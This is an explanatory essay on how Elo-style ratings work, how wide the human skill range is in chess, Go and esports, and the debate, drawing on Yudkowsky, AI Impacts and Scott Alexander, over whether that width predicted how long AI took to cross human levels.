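# How wide the range of human skill is, according to chess, Go and esports ratings, and whether that width predicted the speed of AI

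## What does a player's rating tell you?

A rating is a number that sums up a player's results against other players. Chess federations, Go servers and online games compute ratings for millions of people, mostly with methods based on the work of the physicist Arpad Elo. The US Chess Federation introduced Elo's system in 1960, and FIDE, the International Chess Federation, followed in 1970, according to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*. Bobby Fischer topped FIDE's first list, in 1971, with 2760 points. The same method has since spread to national football teams.

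An Elo rating has meaning only relative to other ratings, so 2760 on its own doesn't measure skill the way 180 centimetres measures height. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points each will score when they play each other.

### From a gap to a prediction, and from a result to a rating

The prediction takes the form of an expected score, which is the share of the points a player should win against a given opponent, with a draw counting as half a point. For a player with a rating lead of d points, the expected score is

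E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

If the two ratings are equal, d is 0, the power of ten is 1, and E is 0.5. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(-0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The weaker player has a lead of minus 200 and an expected score of about 0.24. The two players' expected scores always add up to 1.

An expected score (E) of 0.76 means a player should average 0.76 points per game, which is not the same as a 76% chance of winning. Sixty wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in a hundred games come to 76 points, and so do 76 wins and 24 losses. Elo's method treats the two records alike. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out which chances of a win, draw and loss would justify counting a draw as half a point. They found that a player would have to win with probability E², lose with probability (1 − E)² and draw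 the rest. Two equal players would then draw half their games, which is wrong for games where draws are rare. This does little harm when ranking players, but it is a reason to read E only as a share of points.

Ratings come from comparing the prediction with what happened. After a game the update rule is

R' = R + k(S − E)

where R is the old rating, R' the new one, S the points the player actually scored (1, 0.5 or 0), and k a constant that sets how far a single game can move a rating.

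Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1800, and k is 20. The weaker player's expected score is 0.24. If that player wins, they gain 20 × (1 − 0.24), or 15.2 points, and the opponent loses the same amount. If they draw, they gain 5.2 points, because a draw counts as 0.5, which is more than 0.24. If they lose, they lose 4.8 points. If the 1600 player keeps averaging 0.24 per game against such opponents, the gains and losses cancel and the rating stays the same on average. If the player averages more than that, the rating rises until the expected score matches the actual average.

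A larger k makes ratings adjust faster but also makes them less stable. The FIDE (2023) regulations, which took effect in March 2024, set k at 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, 20 for players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A newcomer would therefore gain about 30 points from the same upset. FIDE also departs from the formula for players below 2650 by counting any rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400.

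The rule has a statistical justification. Szczecinski and Djebbi show that, for games without draws, each update is a small step towards the ratings that would make the observed results most probable. Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, prove that this holds exactly only for the S-shaped logistic curve in the formula above, and that ratings tend to drift back towards players' true skill. They also stress that the formula is an assumption. It can be checked against results, but a low rating does not itself make a player play worse.

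### Points, odds and the arbitrary zero

Large rating gaps are easier to grasp as odds, meaning the favourite's expected points divided by the underdog's, E/(1 − E). For a gap of d points, the formula gives odds of 10^(d/400).

| Rating lead | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

Because the rating gap is in an exponent, adding points multiplies the odds. If Anna leads Ben by 400 points and Ben leads Chloe by 400, Anna outscores Ben 10 to 1 and Ben outscores Chloe 10 to 1, so Anna should outscore Chloe 100 to 1. We can calculate this without Anna and Chloe playing each other, which players so far apart seldom do. Intermediate opponents therefore make it possible to put a beginner and a world champion on one scale, but the bottom of the table rests on extrapolation more than the top does.

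The score that a rating lead predicts depends partly on the curve. Elo originally used the normal distribution, or bell curve, and the logistic version came later because it was easier to compute. The conversion table in FIDE's regulations still fits the bell curve. The two curves barely differ at a 200-point lead, and at 400 points FIDE's table gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.92, against 0.91 from the logistic formula. At 800 points, the logistic curve predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in 100 games, while the bell curve predicts about one in 390. FIDE's table rounds the stronger player's expected score to 1 for any lead above 735 points. Real results at such large gaps may not follow either curve.

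The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player on a list would change no prediction. The size of a point is also arbitrary. Szczecinski and Djebbi note that FIFA, world football's governing body, divides by 600 where FIDE divides by 400, so odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 600 FIFA points. Because the zero is arbitrary, each rating system has to choose an anchor. Elo aimed for a median of 1500 among players keen enough to join the US Chess Federation, according to the University at Buffalo's lecture notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). *ArtifactArena* (2026), which uses Elo ratings to compare artifacts that AI models build, sets the average at 1000.

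This is why ratings can be compared only within one rating pool, a set of players linked by games against each other. The lecturer at Buffalo, an International Master with a chess rating of 2372, remarks that this does not put him above the Buffalo Bills, an American football team rated 1704 in a separate pool. Ratings can also mislead when a small group plays mostly among itself. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, describes Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner who organised many events among a handful of weak fellow inmates and in 1997 reached second place on the US list with a rating of 2789. A writer who reviewed Bloodgood's games put his real strength at no more than 2300.

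A 200-point gap is called a class step, and the stronger player should score about 76% across it. (People often say 75%, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points.) Before Elo, the US federation used a rougher system by Kenneth Harkness that sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo kept that width. The Hungarian writer László Mérő later counted class steps in other games and sports to measure their depth, meaning the number of players one can line up so that each beats the next by a fixed margin. According to the Buffalo notes, chess has about 11 class steps between an adult beginner at 600 and the champion.

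### Uncertainty, teams and hidden ratings

Elo likened rating a player to measuring a bobbing cork with a yardstick on a swaying rope, yet his system gives each player a single number with no margin of error. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this its fundamental weakness, since it treats a rating from five games as being as precise as one from five hundred. Glickman's Glicko system adds a second number, the ratings deviation, which is larger when there is less evidence and makes the rating change faster. If a player has a rating of 1600 and a deviation of 50, there is about a 95% probability that their true rating is between 1500 and 1700. Glicko-2 also allows for sudden improvements in skill. The chess sites Lichess and Chess.com use versions of these systems, according to Perpetual Chess' *Episode 249* (2021), and the team game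 Dota 2 has switched from Elo to Glicko, according to Dot Esports.

A rating system for team games has to infer each player's skill from team results. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) describes the system that Microsoft built for Xbox Live. It keeps an average and an uncertainty for each player, and assumes that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. That assumption may have failed in one of the paper's tests. In four-a-side matches of the shooter Halo 2, TrueSkill was worse than Elo at identifying evenly matched games, perhaps because most of the matches were capture-the-flag, where teammates' efforts do not simply add up. Team results also give less information about each player. Microsoft Research estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 games per player to gauge skill in one-against-one play, and 91 in matches between two teams of eight.

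Most online games keep a matchmaking rating, or MMR, to pair players of similar strength, and many do not show it. Riot Games' *MMR, Rank, and LP* explains that League of Legends hides each player's MMR and displays a rank instead. At the start of a season the rank drops while the MMR stays the same. A player also has separate MMRs for normal games, solo or duo ranked games and flexible-team ranked games. TrueSkill leaderboards show a player's estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty, so a newcomer whose estimated skill is 25 appears as 0. Before treating a published ladder as a distribution of skill, a reader has to find out which of these numbers it contains.

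### Where a player stands in the pool

An Elo gap compares two players. To place one player among many, statisticians use the standard deviation, which measures how widely a pool's ratings spread around their average, and the percentile, which is the share of the pool with lower ratings than the player.

In an invented pool whose ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 300, a player rated 1800 is at the 84th percentile, a player rated 2100 is at about the 98th, and a player rated 2400 is at the 99.9th. A player who climbs from 1500 to 1800 passes a third of the pool, while a player who climbs from 2100 to 2400 passes about one in fifty. The two climbs are the same size in skill, because a 300-point advantage means an expected score of 0.85 at either level. Percentiles are therefore a poor way to express how far the best players are from the very good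 ones.

Elo assumed that each player's performance varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 points. The standard deviation of ratings across a whole pool of players is a separate quantity and need not be 200.

The average and the percentiles also depend on who is in the pool. Men once needed 2205 points to enter FIDE's list. From 1993 the federation lowered the minimum in stages to 1000, then raised it to 1400 in 2024. Howard counts 555 players on the first list and about 560,000 in July 2026. The average rating fell steeply over that time, but the average among players rated 2205 or more has hardly changed since the early 1980s. A master whose strength stayed the same therefore rose through the percentiles.

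### Human range, median-to-champion gap and crossing time

These tools can measure how widely people differ at a game. The human range is the distance in skill between a beginner and the best human. The median-to-champion gap is the distance between the middle player of a stated pool and the best human.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI, puts the human range in chess at 800, for a beginner, to 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak in 2014. That is 2,082 points, or a little over ten class steps. The top end is fairly solid, though AI Impacts suspects it would be lower if top players had not learned from chess programs. The bottom end depends on which beginners are counted. Starting from the Buffalo notes' adult beginner at 600 widens the range by one class step, and starting from young school beginners, whose ratings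 go below 100, widens it by more than three. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts points out that human performance on most tasks goes all the way down to nothing, so a human range has no definite width unless its bottom is stated.

Measuring the gap between the median player and the champion avoids having to define a beginner, but the result depends on who is counted. AI Impacts quotes a rule of thumb that the average player is rated about 1500, which would put the gap near 1,400 points, two thirds of the range from beginner to champion. When FIDE listed only players rated 2205 or higher, the median player on its list could be no more than about 550 points below Fischer's 2760. If all of humanity is counted, the median person is a beginner or weaker, since most people do not play, and the gap covers the whole range.

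Much of the disagreement over how different people are depends on this choice. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, claims at the start that the median practitioner of many skills is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The author later estimates that Carlsen is 10 to 1,000 times as far from the median human as the median human is from a dumb one. Among chess players, the rule-of-thumb figures give a ratio of about two (1,382 points above the average player, 700 below). A ratio of ten or more requires a median almost at beginner level, which is what one gets by counting people who have never studied the game. One reply objects that the median person's level mostly reflects how much training that person has had. That seems right for chess ratings, which don't separate talent from practice whether one counts only players or everyone.

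Crossing time is the number of years between the first program at human beginner level and the first one better than every human. For chess, AI Impacts counts about 49 years, from a 1957 program rated roughly 800 to 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human one. It does not use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, as the end date because winning one match does not establish a higher rating. Using that date would give 40 years. Crossing time also measures the progress of a whole field, not the training of a single system. The LessWrong author applies the same convention to AlphaZero, which passed the best humans after hours of playing against itself, decades after the first programs reached weak human level.

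## Why does the width of the human range matter for AI forecasts?

Researchers became interested in the human range because its width affects how much warning people will get as AI improves. An AI system at the level of a mediocre worker could already change the economy, and a system better than every human could be far more dangerous. If the human range is narrow, superhuman systems should arrive soon after mediocre ones, but a wide range may give people years or decades in between to study the systems and make them safe.

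### The case for a narrow range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who has long warned about superhuman AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the human range of intelligence is narrow. He wrote that we deal socially only with other humans, so intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, the last two almost touching, and a great deal of empty space to the right.

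Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and whatever genetic differences separate them are minor "engine tweaks" next to the differences between a human and a chimpanzee. He also thinks there is plenty of room above Einstein, because human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over food, and need their full power to multiply two three-digit numbers. He concedes that the planet-sized minds he pictures at the far right of his diagram come from science fiction, which isn't evidence. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The philosopher Nick Bostrom sided with Yudkowsky and used the same picture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

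Yudkowsky's line shows distances between brain designs, but a forecast about AI depends on how much work engineers must do, so it needs a further step. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* explains that step before rejecting it. If imperceptible changes separate the least intelligent human from the sharpest, developers should cross that band "in a blink", and AI will not spend years being employable but limited. The blogger Scott Alexander put dates on the idea, suggesting that AI might reach mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

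Shared anatomy is weak evidence that human minds are close together in ability. Mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, as one reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, so a list of shared parts would put the mouse close to Einstein too. To forecast AI progress from Yudkowsky's picture, one has to know how much a given difference in design changes performance, or how hard that difference is for an engineer to reproduce.

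### Games, laboratories and runners

AI Impacts replied in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range looks large compared with the space below it. The reply leaves open how much room there is above Einstein, so Yudkowsky could still be right that there is a lot.

The main evidence comes from games. Programs took decades to go from weak to champion play in chess, Go and draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft. Progress was faster on ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs, where AI Impacts counts only three years between the levels of an untrained and a trained human. AI Impacts cautions that its best-documented cases are board games, and that general intelligence might behave differently, partly because training may affect it less.

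A second kind of evidence comes from comparing people with each other. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. Both gaps are among people already good enough to enter the field. Their causes are less clear, and AI Impacts allows that learning or non-cognitive skills may explain much of the difference.

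AI Impacts answers the anatomical argument by pointing out that similar bodies can perform very differently. Runners all have nearly the same physical design, yet the fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners and a mile about four times as fast.

### Why harmful mutations matter

AI Impacts also offers a reason why nearly identical brains could differ so much in ability. Each generation brings new mutations, and some impair the brain. Natural selection removes harmful mutations only gradually, so some always remain in the population. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation adds one harmful mutation per person and selection removes 1% of those already there. The average then settles at 100 per person, where gains and losses match. By chance some people will carry 85 and others 115, and if the mutations affect thinking, those people will differ in ability.

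That calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, however hard it was to invent, and it doesn't follow that adding a random part would make it better. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of people who are brain-dead. Their brains often have much the same architecture as those of living people, but nobody would conclude that an engineer who had built the equivalent of a dead brain was nearly finished.

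This weakens the inference that because human brains are similar, the engineering path between their levels of ability is short. It equally weakens the opposite inference, that large differences between people must mean slow progress for AI, so most of the evidence for a wide range comes from the history of games. Better knowledge of why people differ could change that. For instance, if new brain structures were spreading and making people smarter, that would suggest better designs are not so hard to find.

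### Alexander's attempt to reconcile the two

Scott Alexander once held the narrow view and used Go to argue for it. In 1997 the best Go program needed 11 handicap stones, extra stones placed at the start, to beat an 11-year-old. By September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. The rise to champion level took about twenty years if measured from the level of a child, but six months if measured from professional level.

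In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander wrote that the longer records collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts had changed his mind about the facts. He then looked for an explanation, but the mutation argument seemed to him to leave out the puzzling part. He still found it hard to believe that the step from a mouse to an average person wasn't much bigger than the step from an average person to Einstein.

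Alexander suggested that the brain may be bad at chess because it evolved for other work. He compared it to a powerful gaming computer locked so that it runs only Minecraft. A calculator built from Minecraft blocks would manage only a couple of operations per second, however fast the computer. Weak chess players might be using their brains in a similarly inefficient way, while masters use more of the brain's real power. The human range in chess would then be wide even if minds in general were not very different. Alexander offered driving as a counterexample, since it relies on vision and movement, which the brain did evolve for. It seemed to him when he wrote that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

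He also considered that a program may average out to a human level because it is far above humans at some parts of a task and far below them at others. He thought this was true but didn't see why the average should land inside the human range so often.

The explanation Alexander found most complete, though he could hardly believe it, was that Hofstadter was right and human intelligence varies widely. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that gained points steadily and took five years to reach the chimpanzee would need another 45 to reach Einstein. Alexander found some weak support in brain volumes, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, against 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. This explanation is reassuring in that AI would spend a long time inside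 the human range. But it would also mean that evolution greatly increased intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

Several commenters on the essay suspected that the human range looks wide because of which tasks researchers choose. Researchers compare humans and machines where the contest is close. "Computer" was once a human occupation, but machines overtook people at arithmetic so quickly that nobody graphed it. Another commenter replied that this explains why comparisons find AI near human level, but not why AI takes so long to get from the bottom of that level to the top. Both points seem right, and they are connected, because a task with a wide human range stays a close contest for longer and so is more likely to attract attention. Games with long rating histories may therefore overstate how wide the range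 is for tasks in general.

### Is Elo the right ruler?

Much of this disagreement depends on how one measures a gap. Alexander ran into this problem with the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger if one subtracts (5 against 2), but the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger if one divides (a factor of 5 against 3).

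The same thing happened with chess in the LessWrong discussion whose author put Carlsen 10 to 1,000 times as far from the median human as the median is from a dumb one. One participant proposed rough Elo ratings of 0 for a player who moves at random, 1000 for the median player and 2850 for Carlsen. The upper gap is then 1.85 times the lower one. The author preferred to convert the gaps into odds:

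- median over random player: 10^(1000/400), or about 316 to 1
- Carlsen over median: 10^(1850/400), or about 42,000 to 1

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 133, which is why the author thought the median player was so much closer to the bottom. The other participant objected that odds multiply, so they can't be treated as distances on a line. The lower gap is 1,000 rating points, and two steps of that size up from the median would reach 3000, which is above Carlsen. The upper gap, supposedly 133 times the size of the lower one, is therefore less than twice its size.

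The objection is correct for drawing Yudkowsky's line, because lengths on a line have to add up, and Elo points do. But the choice of scale is less obvious when the question is about consequences, because many achievements are open only to the best. The same participant guessed that the best theoretical physicists make Nobel-worthy discoveries at a hundred times the rate of the median professional.

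Another comment explains how human brains could be as alike as Yudkowsky believes while scientific output varies as much as Shockley observed. The psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and the worst of a thousand people on abilities with natural units, such as running, and found that the ratio was surprisingly often only two or three. Skilled work may need several such abilities. If success were the product of five of them, and the best person had 2.5 times as much of each as the worst, the best would accomplish about 98 times as much.

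Comparisons across species are rarer. One participant found a study from the 1960s in which subjects learned to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760 and the best human group 138. The difference in trials between the children and the best humans was about the same as between the children and the monkeys. The ratios were further apart, since the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans and the monkeys needed 1.9 times as many as the children. However, this is a single study, and young children are a poor stand-in for the least able adults.

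### Yudkowsky's chess story

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November 2025 with a fictional story about chess ratings, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town club player, believes that he belongs to the "top tier" of chess, where players have different strengths and nobody is simply better. He puts his chances against a visiting International Master at forty-sixty. A young woman named Tessa looks up the rating gap for an expected score of 0.4 and finds that it is about 70 points, so he would have to be rated 2330 to have those chances against a master rated 2400. He loses badly to the master, who is also playing two other opponents and editing an essay, and he learns nothing from the loss.

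Humman objects that no single number inside a player's head determines how well they play. Tessa answers that Elo requires only that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. She pictures an arrow for every possible position, pointing to whichever of two players would choose the better move. When ninety percent of the arrows point the same way, one number predicts the results well, even though the underlying skills are many and uneven.

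The story then applies the argument to AI. Humman holds that any species with language has reached the top tier of intelligence, so nothing could be truly smarter than he is. Tessa replies that he isn't as smart as the mathematician John von Neumann, so he should already know that his own mind is not the limit. The emphasis differs from that of the 2008 essay, because the story relies on the gaps between humans being large enough to matter and claims only that the gap above the best human could be much wider.

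Many LessWrong readers disliked it. Some found Humman a straw man, and one complained that he is surprised when the master castles early, which is standard advice for beginners. The same reader objected more seriously that Tessa's arrows assume one move is simply better than another. A move might be good against cautious players and bad against aggressive ones, as rock is good only against scissors. The reader cited a 2020 DeepMind paper, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* by Czarnecki and colleagues, which suggests that games have a main axis of skill along which stronger strategies beat weaker ones, with rock-paper-scissors cycles among strategies at each level. The cycles become rarer towards the top. Another reader added that cycles rarely matter between two players picked at random, because the difference in skill outweighs them, but can matter among players with nearly equal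 ratings.

A different reply described two hypothetical chess programs that both play perfectly, meaning they never spoil a drawn or won position. One sets traps and beats every human. The other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn, and otherwise keeps the game as simple as it can. If perfect play from both sides leads to a draw, the second program draws with everyone, and Elo's formula gives it a rating near the average of its opponents. Elo therefore measures success against a particular population of players, which is not quite the same as closeness to perfect play. People who have more success against other players usually also play closer to perfectly, so the objection matters more for comparing humans with machines than for ranking humans.

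The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects linear models of intelligence and argues that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, don't justify assuming broad abilities elsewhere. On that view, a single scale could work well for chess even if none exists for intelligence in general.

### What ratings could check

Rating data can't place a mouse on the chess scale, so they cannot test Yudkowsky's full line. They can test the part of the dispute that concerns time. If a program gains rating at a steady pace, then

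crossing time = human range / rating points gained per year

The narrow view predicts that AI crosses the human range quickly, at least compared with the time it took to reach the bottom of the range. Chess seems to be evidence against this view, since the crossing took up most of the history of computing. By AI Impacts' figures, AI gained 2,082 points over 49 years, or about 42 points per year. The wide view predicts long crossings and, if AI improves at a similar yearly pace in each game, longer ones where the human range is wider. A game with twice the range of chess should then have taken about twice as long.

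Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he considers general-purpose AI's recent crossing of that distance fast, at about five years, or less than 7% of the field's 75 years. He adds that AI arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024, which would make the crossing even shorter. As with Go, the measured time depends heavily on where one sets the bottom of the range.

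The third expectation, which comes from the mutation argument, is that the width of the human range could be a poor guide to how long AI took to cross it. If the spread among humans mostly reflects accidents in how human brains turn out, it need not match how hard it is for engineers to build a program that plays the game well.

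## How far apart are ordinary chess players and the world champion?

In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen had the highest chess rating in the world, 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The median player on FIDE's list is rated about 1,100 points below him. The median member of the US federation is rated almost 2,000 points below him, although the two federations' scales don't match exactly.

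### From the top of FIDE's list to the middle

FIDE's standard rating list covers slow games played in person. Howard counted about 560,000 players on it in July 2026, up from 502,209 in May 2025 (Friedel 2025, *Chess Statistics Today*). Many listed players no longer compete. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* (2026) counted 297,286 active players in June 2026.

Each player's profile on FIDE's site appears to give two world ranks, one among active players and one among everyone on the list. In spring 2026 a player rated 1809 was about 73,700th among active players and 198,000th overall. A player rated 1564 was about 161,000th and 409,000th. Interpolating between these two players puts the median at about 1600 for active players and a little above 1700 for the whole list. The active median is probably lower because so many active players are young. Of the players ChessStats sorts by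 age, 41% are under 20.

Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, found 20,088 players rated 2200 or higher in January 2024. Every January list since 2010 had contained between 20,000 and 21,000. According to Friedel, the player ranked 102nd in May 2025 was rated 2633. A smooth curve through these figures gives rough estimates for the ranks in between. The estimates may be off by a few dozen rating points because the counts come from different years.

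| Place on the full FIDE list | Rating | Points below the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (Carlsen, December 2026) | 2804 | |
| 100th | about 2635 | 170 |
| 99th percentile (5,600th) | about 2330 | 305 |
| 10,000th | about 2275 | 55 |
| 90th percentile (56,000th) | about 2070 | 205 |
| Median (280,000th) | about 1715 | 355 |
| 1st percentile | about 1400 | 315 |

The player ranked 10,000th is above 98% of the list but only about halfway, in points, from the median to Carlsen. A player who climbs from the median to 10,000th place passes 270,000 people and gains about 560 points. Fewer than 10,000 people are spread over the remaining 530 points, with 99 of them in the last 170.

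The highest rating also changes over time. In June 2026 Carlsen was rated 2841, 49 points above Hikaru Nakamura in second place, who was 39 points above the tenth player. By December Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana were only 12 points behind Carlsen. One player's bad tournament can thus narrow the measured human range by dozens of points, and using Carlsen's 2014 peak of 2882 would widen it by 78. The world champion's rating is an even less steady marker. D. Gukesh held the title in 2025, but ChessStats ranked Gukesh 18th in June 2026, with a rating of 2732. The highest-rated player is the better choice for measuring the human range.

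### Why the median is 838 in one pool and 1700 in another

US Chess has over 112,000 members, according to USCF Sales' *The US Chess Federation*. Its median rating for slow games was 838 on 1 June 2026, about 850 points below the median on FIDE's list. The US median comes from *I visualized United States Chess Federation (USCF) ratings by state* (k2xl, 2026), which uses the federation's public data.

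The main reason is that American schoolchildren join the federation in large numbers. Among members with established ratings, according to a forum thread from about 2008, *Ratings Distribution Charts*, the median adult was in class B (1600 to 1799), while the median for all members was in class E (1000 to 1199). Including children therefore lowered the median by three classes. US Chess' *USCF Ratings Distribution Charts* (2004) listed scholastic members separately, and all 80 members rated 2600 or more were outside that category.

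FIDE's minimum widens the difference. It lists nobody below 1400, so a child with an American rating of 500 is part of one median and invisible in the other. (Neither median includes the far larger number of people who have never played.)

Online chess players are a different group, and their ratings start from a different number. Lichess, a free site, starts every newcomer at 1500 and adjusts from there. Its weekly rating charts cover only people who played that week. One week's chart for rapid chess, where each player has roughly ten minutes or more, covered about 518,000 people, half of them rated below about 1450.

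Lichess has a separate rating pool for each speed of play, so ratings from different pools aren't directly comparable. According to a user's post, *Rating/Percentile distribution of different time controls*, a rating of 2200 was at the 98th percentile in rapid, the 96th in blitz (a few minutes per player) and the 93rd in bullet (a minute or two). The people who play bullet every week are a different group with a different spread of ratings, so a 2200 bullet player isn't necessarily worse at chess than a 2200 rapid player.

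A player's rank on Lichess can differ between the leaderboard and the weekly rating chart. In *Difference between "rating stats" graph, and sidebar & leaderboard*, EmperorBundaloy had a blitz rating of 2668 and was 427th on the leaderboard, but the chart showed only 131 players at 2650 or higher and 88 at 2675 or higher. The leaderboard includes several times as many strong players because it keeps people for longer after they stop playing.

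On Chess.com, the largest commercial site, ratings go above 3300, according to notes by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. That is 500 points above Carlsen's FIDE rating, but it doesn't mean that anyone on the site is 500 points better than he is.

### Converting one pool's ratings into another's

Comparing ratings from two pools requires people who play in both. The simplest method is to average the difference between these players' two ratings. If a thousand players average 2500 in one pool and 2280 in the other, subtracting 220 converts a rating from the first pool to the second. This works only if a point represents the same difference in skill in both pools. If a 200-point gap in one corresponds to a 150-point gap in the other, the conversion also needs a multiplier, which can be estimated by fitting a line through the pairs of ratings.

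Regan made a similar comparison using Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's regular event for players with official titles. The players' Chess.com ratings were more than 200 points above their FIDE ratings. People with ratings in two pools are rarely typical of either one, and these players are nearly all strong, so we can't infer much from the figure about the gap for a beginner.

US Chess uses such a conversion to give a starting rating to new players who already have a FIDE rating. FIDE changed its scale on 1 March 2024, and US Chess later corrected its formula, backdating the correction to that day. Older conversion tables are therefore wrong for most FIDE ratings below 2000.

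The same comparison can reveal separate pools of players within one rating system. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, by the blogger vladchess, compared FIDE's June 2025 list, country by country, with the Universal Rating System, which separately rates many of the same people. FIDE ratings were systematically too high in some countries and too low in others. To illustrate, vladchess imagines two 1800 players, one from Denmark and one from Sri Lanka, one of whom would beat the other nine times out of ten. That hypothetical result would require a real gap of about 380 points.

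Some tournament evidence suggests that Indian players are underrated. At the 2024 Sunway Sitges open in Spain, about 20 Indian players had ratings below 2000, and only one finished lower than their rating predicted. But this was one event, and the amateurs who travel from India to Spain may be the ones who are improving fastest. The grandmaster and economist David Smerdon attributes the underrating to a lack of money, because poorer federations register fewer tournaments with FIDE. vladchess thinks the number of active young players matters more. In both accounts, a country's players mostly exchange points with each other, so their ratings can drift away from everyone else's, as happened to a greater degree with Claude Bloodgood's prison games.

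### Eleven steps from beginner to champion

The table lists Regan's 11 class steps. At each step, the stronger player has an expected score of about 0.76. The last column gives the odds for a 2800 player against a player at each of the other levels.

| Rating | Who is there | Odds for a 2800 player |
|---|---|---|
| 2800 | Carlsen | |
| 2600 | Informal threshold for a "super-grandmaster" | 3.2 to 1 |
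| 2400 | Threshold for an International Master | 10 to 1 |
| 2200 | Lowest US master | 32 to 1 |
| 2000 | Lowest US "expert" | 100 to 1 |
| 1800 | Top quarter of active FIDE players | 320 to 1 |
| 1600 | Median active FIDE player | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1400 | FIDE's minimum | 3,200 to 1 |
| 1200 | Bottom of US class D | 10,000 to 1 |
| 1000 | Bottom of US class E | 32,000 to 1 |
| 800 | Close to the median US member | 100,000 to 1 |
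| 600 | Adult beginner | 320,000 to 1 |

Regan says an International Master could expect one draw in ten games against Carlsen. According to the last row, a beginner would score one point in about 320,000 games against him. No one will play enough games to test this, and a beginner's rare points would probably come from Carlsen falling ill or losing on time.

The chain also mixes rating scales. The rows below 1400 have no counterpart on FIDE's list, and American ratings differ somewhat from FIDE's. More seriously, the 0.76 at each link is a predicted score, and when Sonas compared it with millions of real games, the favourites scored lower.

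### How FIDE's ratings stretched

A player's rating can stay the same for twenty years while their strength changes. Players call it inflation when a given rating comes to stand for less skill, and deflation when it comes to stand for more. Both are possible because the update rule mostly moves points from one player to another. Suppose a newcomer's first rating is 1100 but the newcomer already plays like a 1400. On the way up to 1400, the newcomer takes about 300 points from opponents (if everyone has the same k). Those opponents are now underrated, so they take points from their next opponents.

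Games can also add points to the pool. When a junior with a k of 40 beats an adult with a k of 20, the junior gains twice what the adult loses. But if two improving juniors play each other, their game adds no points, even though both are getting stronger.

Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE for about 15 years, looked for drift in the ratings by comparing predicted with actual scores. In standard games over the five years to 2023, players with a 200-point lead scored 68%, which fits a lead of about 130 points, while FIDE's table predicts 76%. Players with a 500-point lead scored about 85%, which fits a lead of 300. In blitz, players with a 500-point lead scored only 82%.

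Sonas also grouped players by rating and measured how each group scored against opponents rated near 1400. Players rated near 1000 were expected to score 8% but scored 19%, as expected of players rated 1144. Players rated near 2000 performed like players rated 1731. The two groups were 1,000 rating points apart, but their results matched a gap of less than 600. Results against opponents rated near 1800 were similar. Sonas tried eight or ten methods, and they all suggested that the real gaps between players rated from 1000 to 2000 were about 60% of the listed gaps.

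Sonas's middle groups show that the ratings were too spread out, rather than too low for weak players and too high for strong ones. Players near 1600 did worse than predicted against weaker opponents and better than predicted against stronger ones, whereas an overrated group would have done worse than predicted against both. Measuring the human range with these ratings would therefore overstate it.

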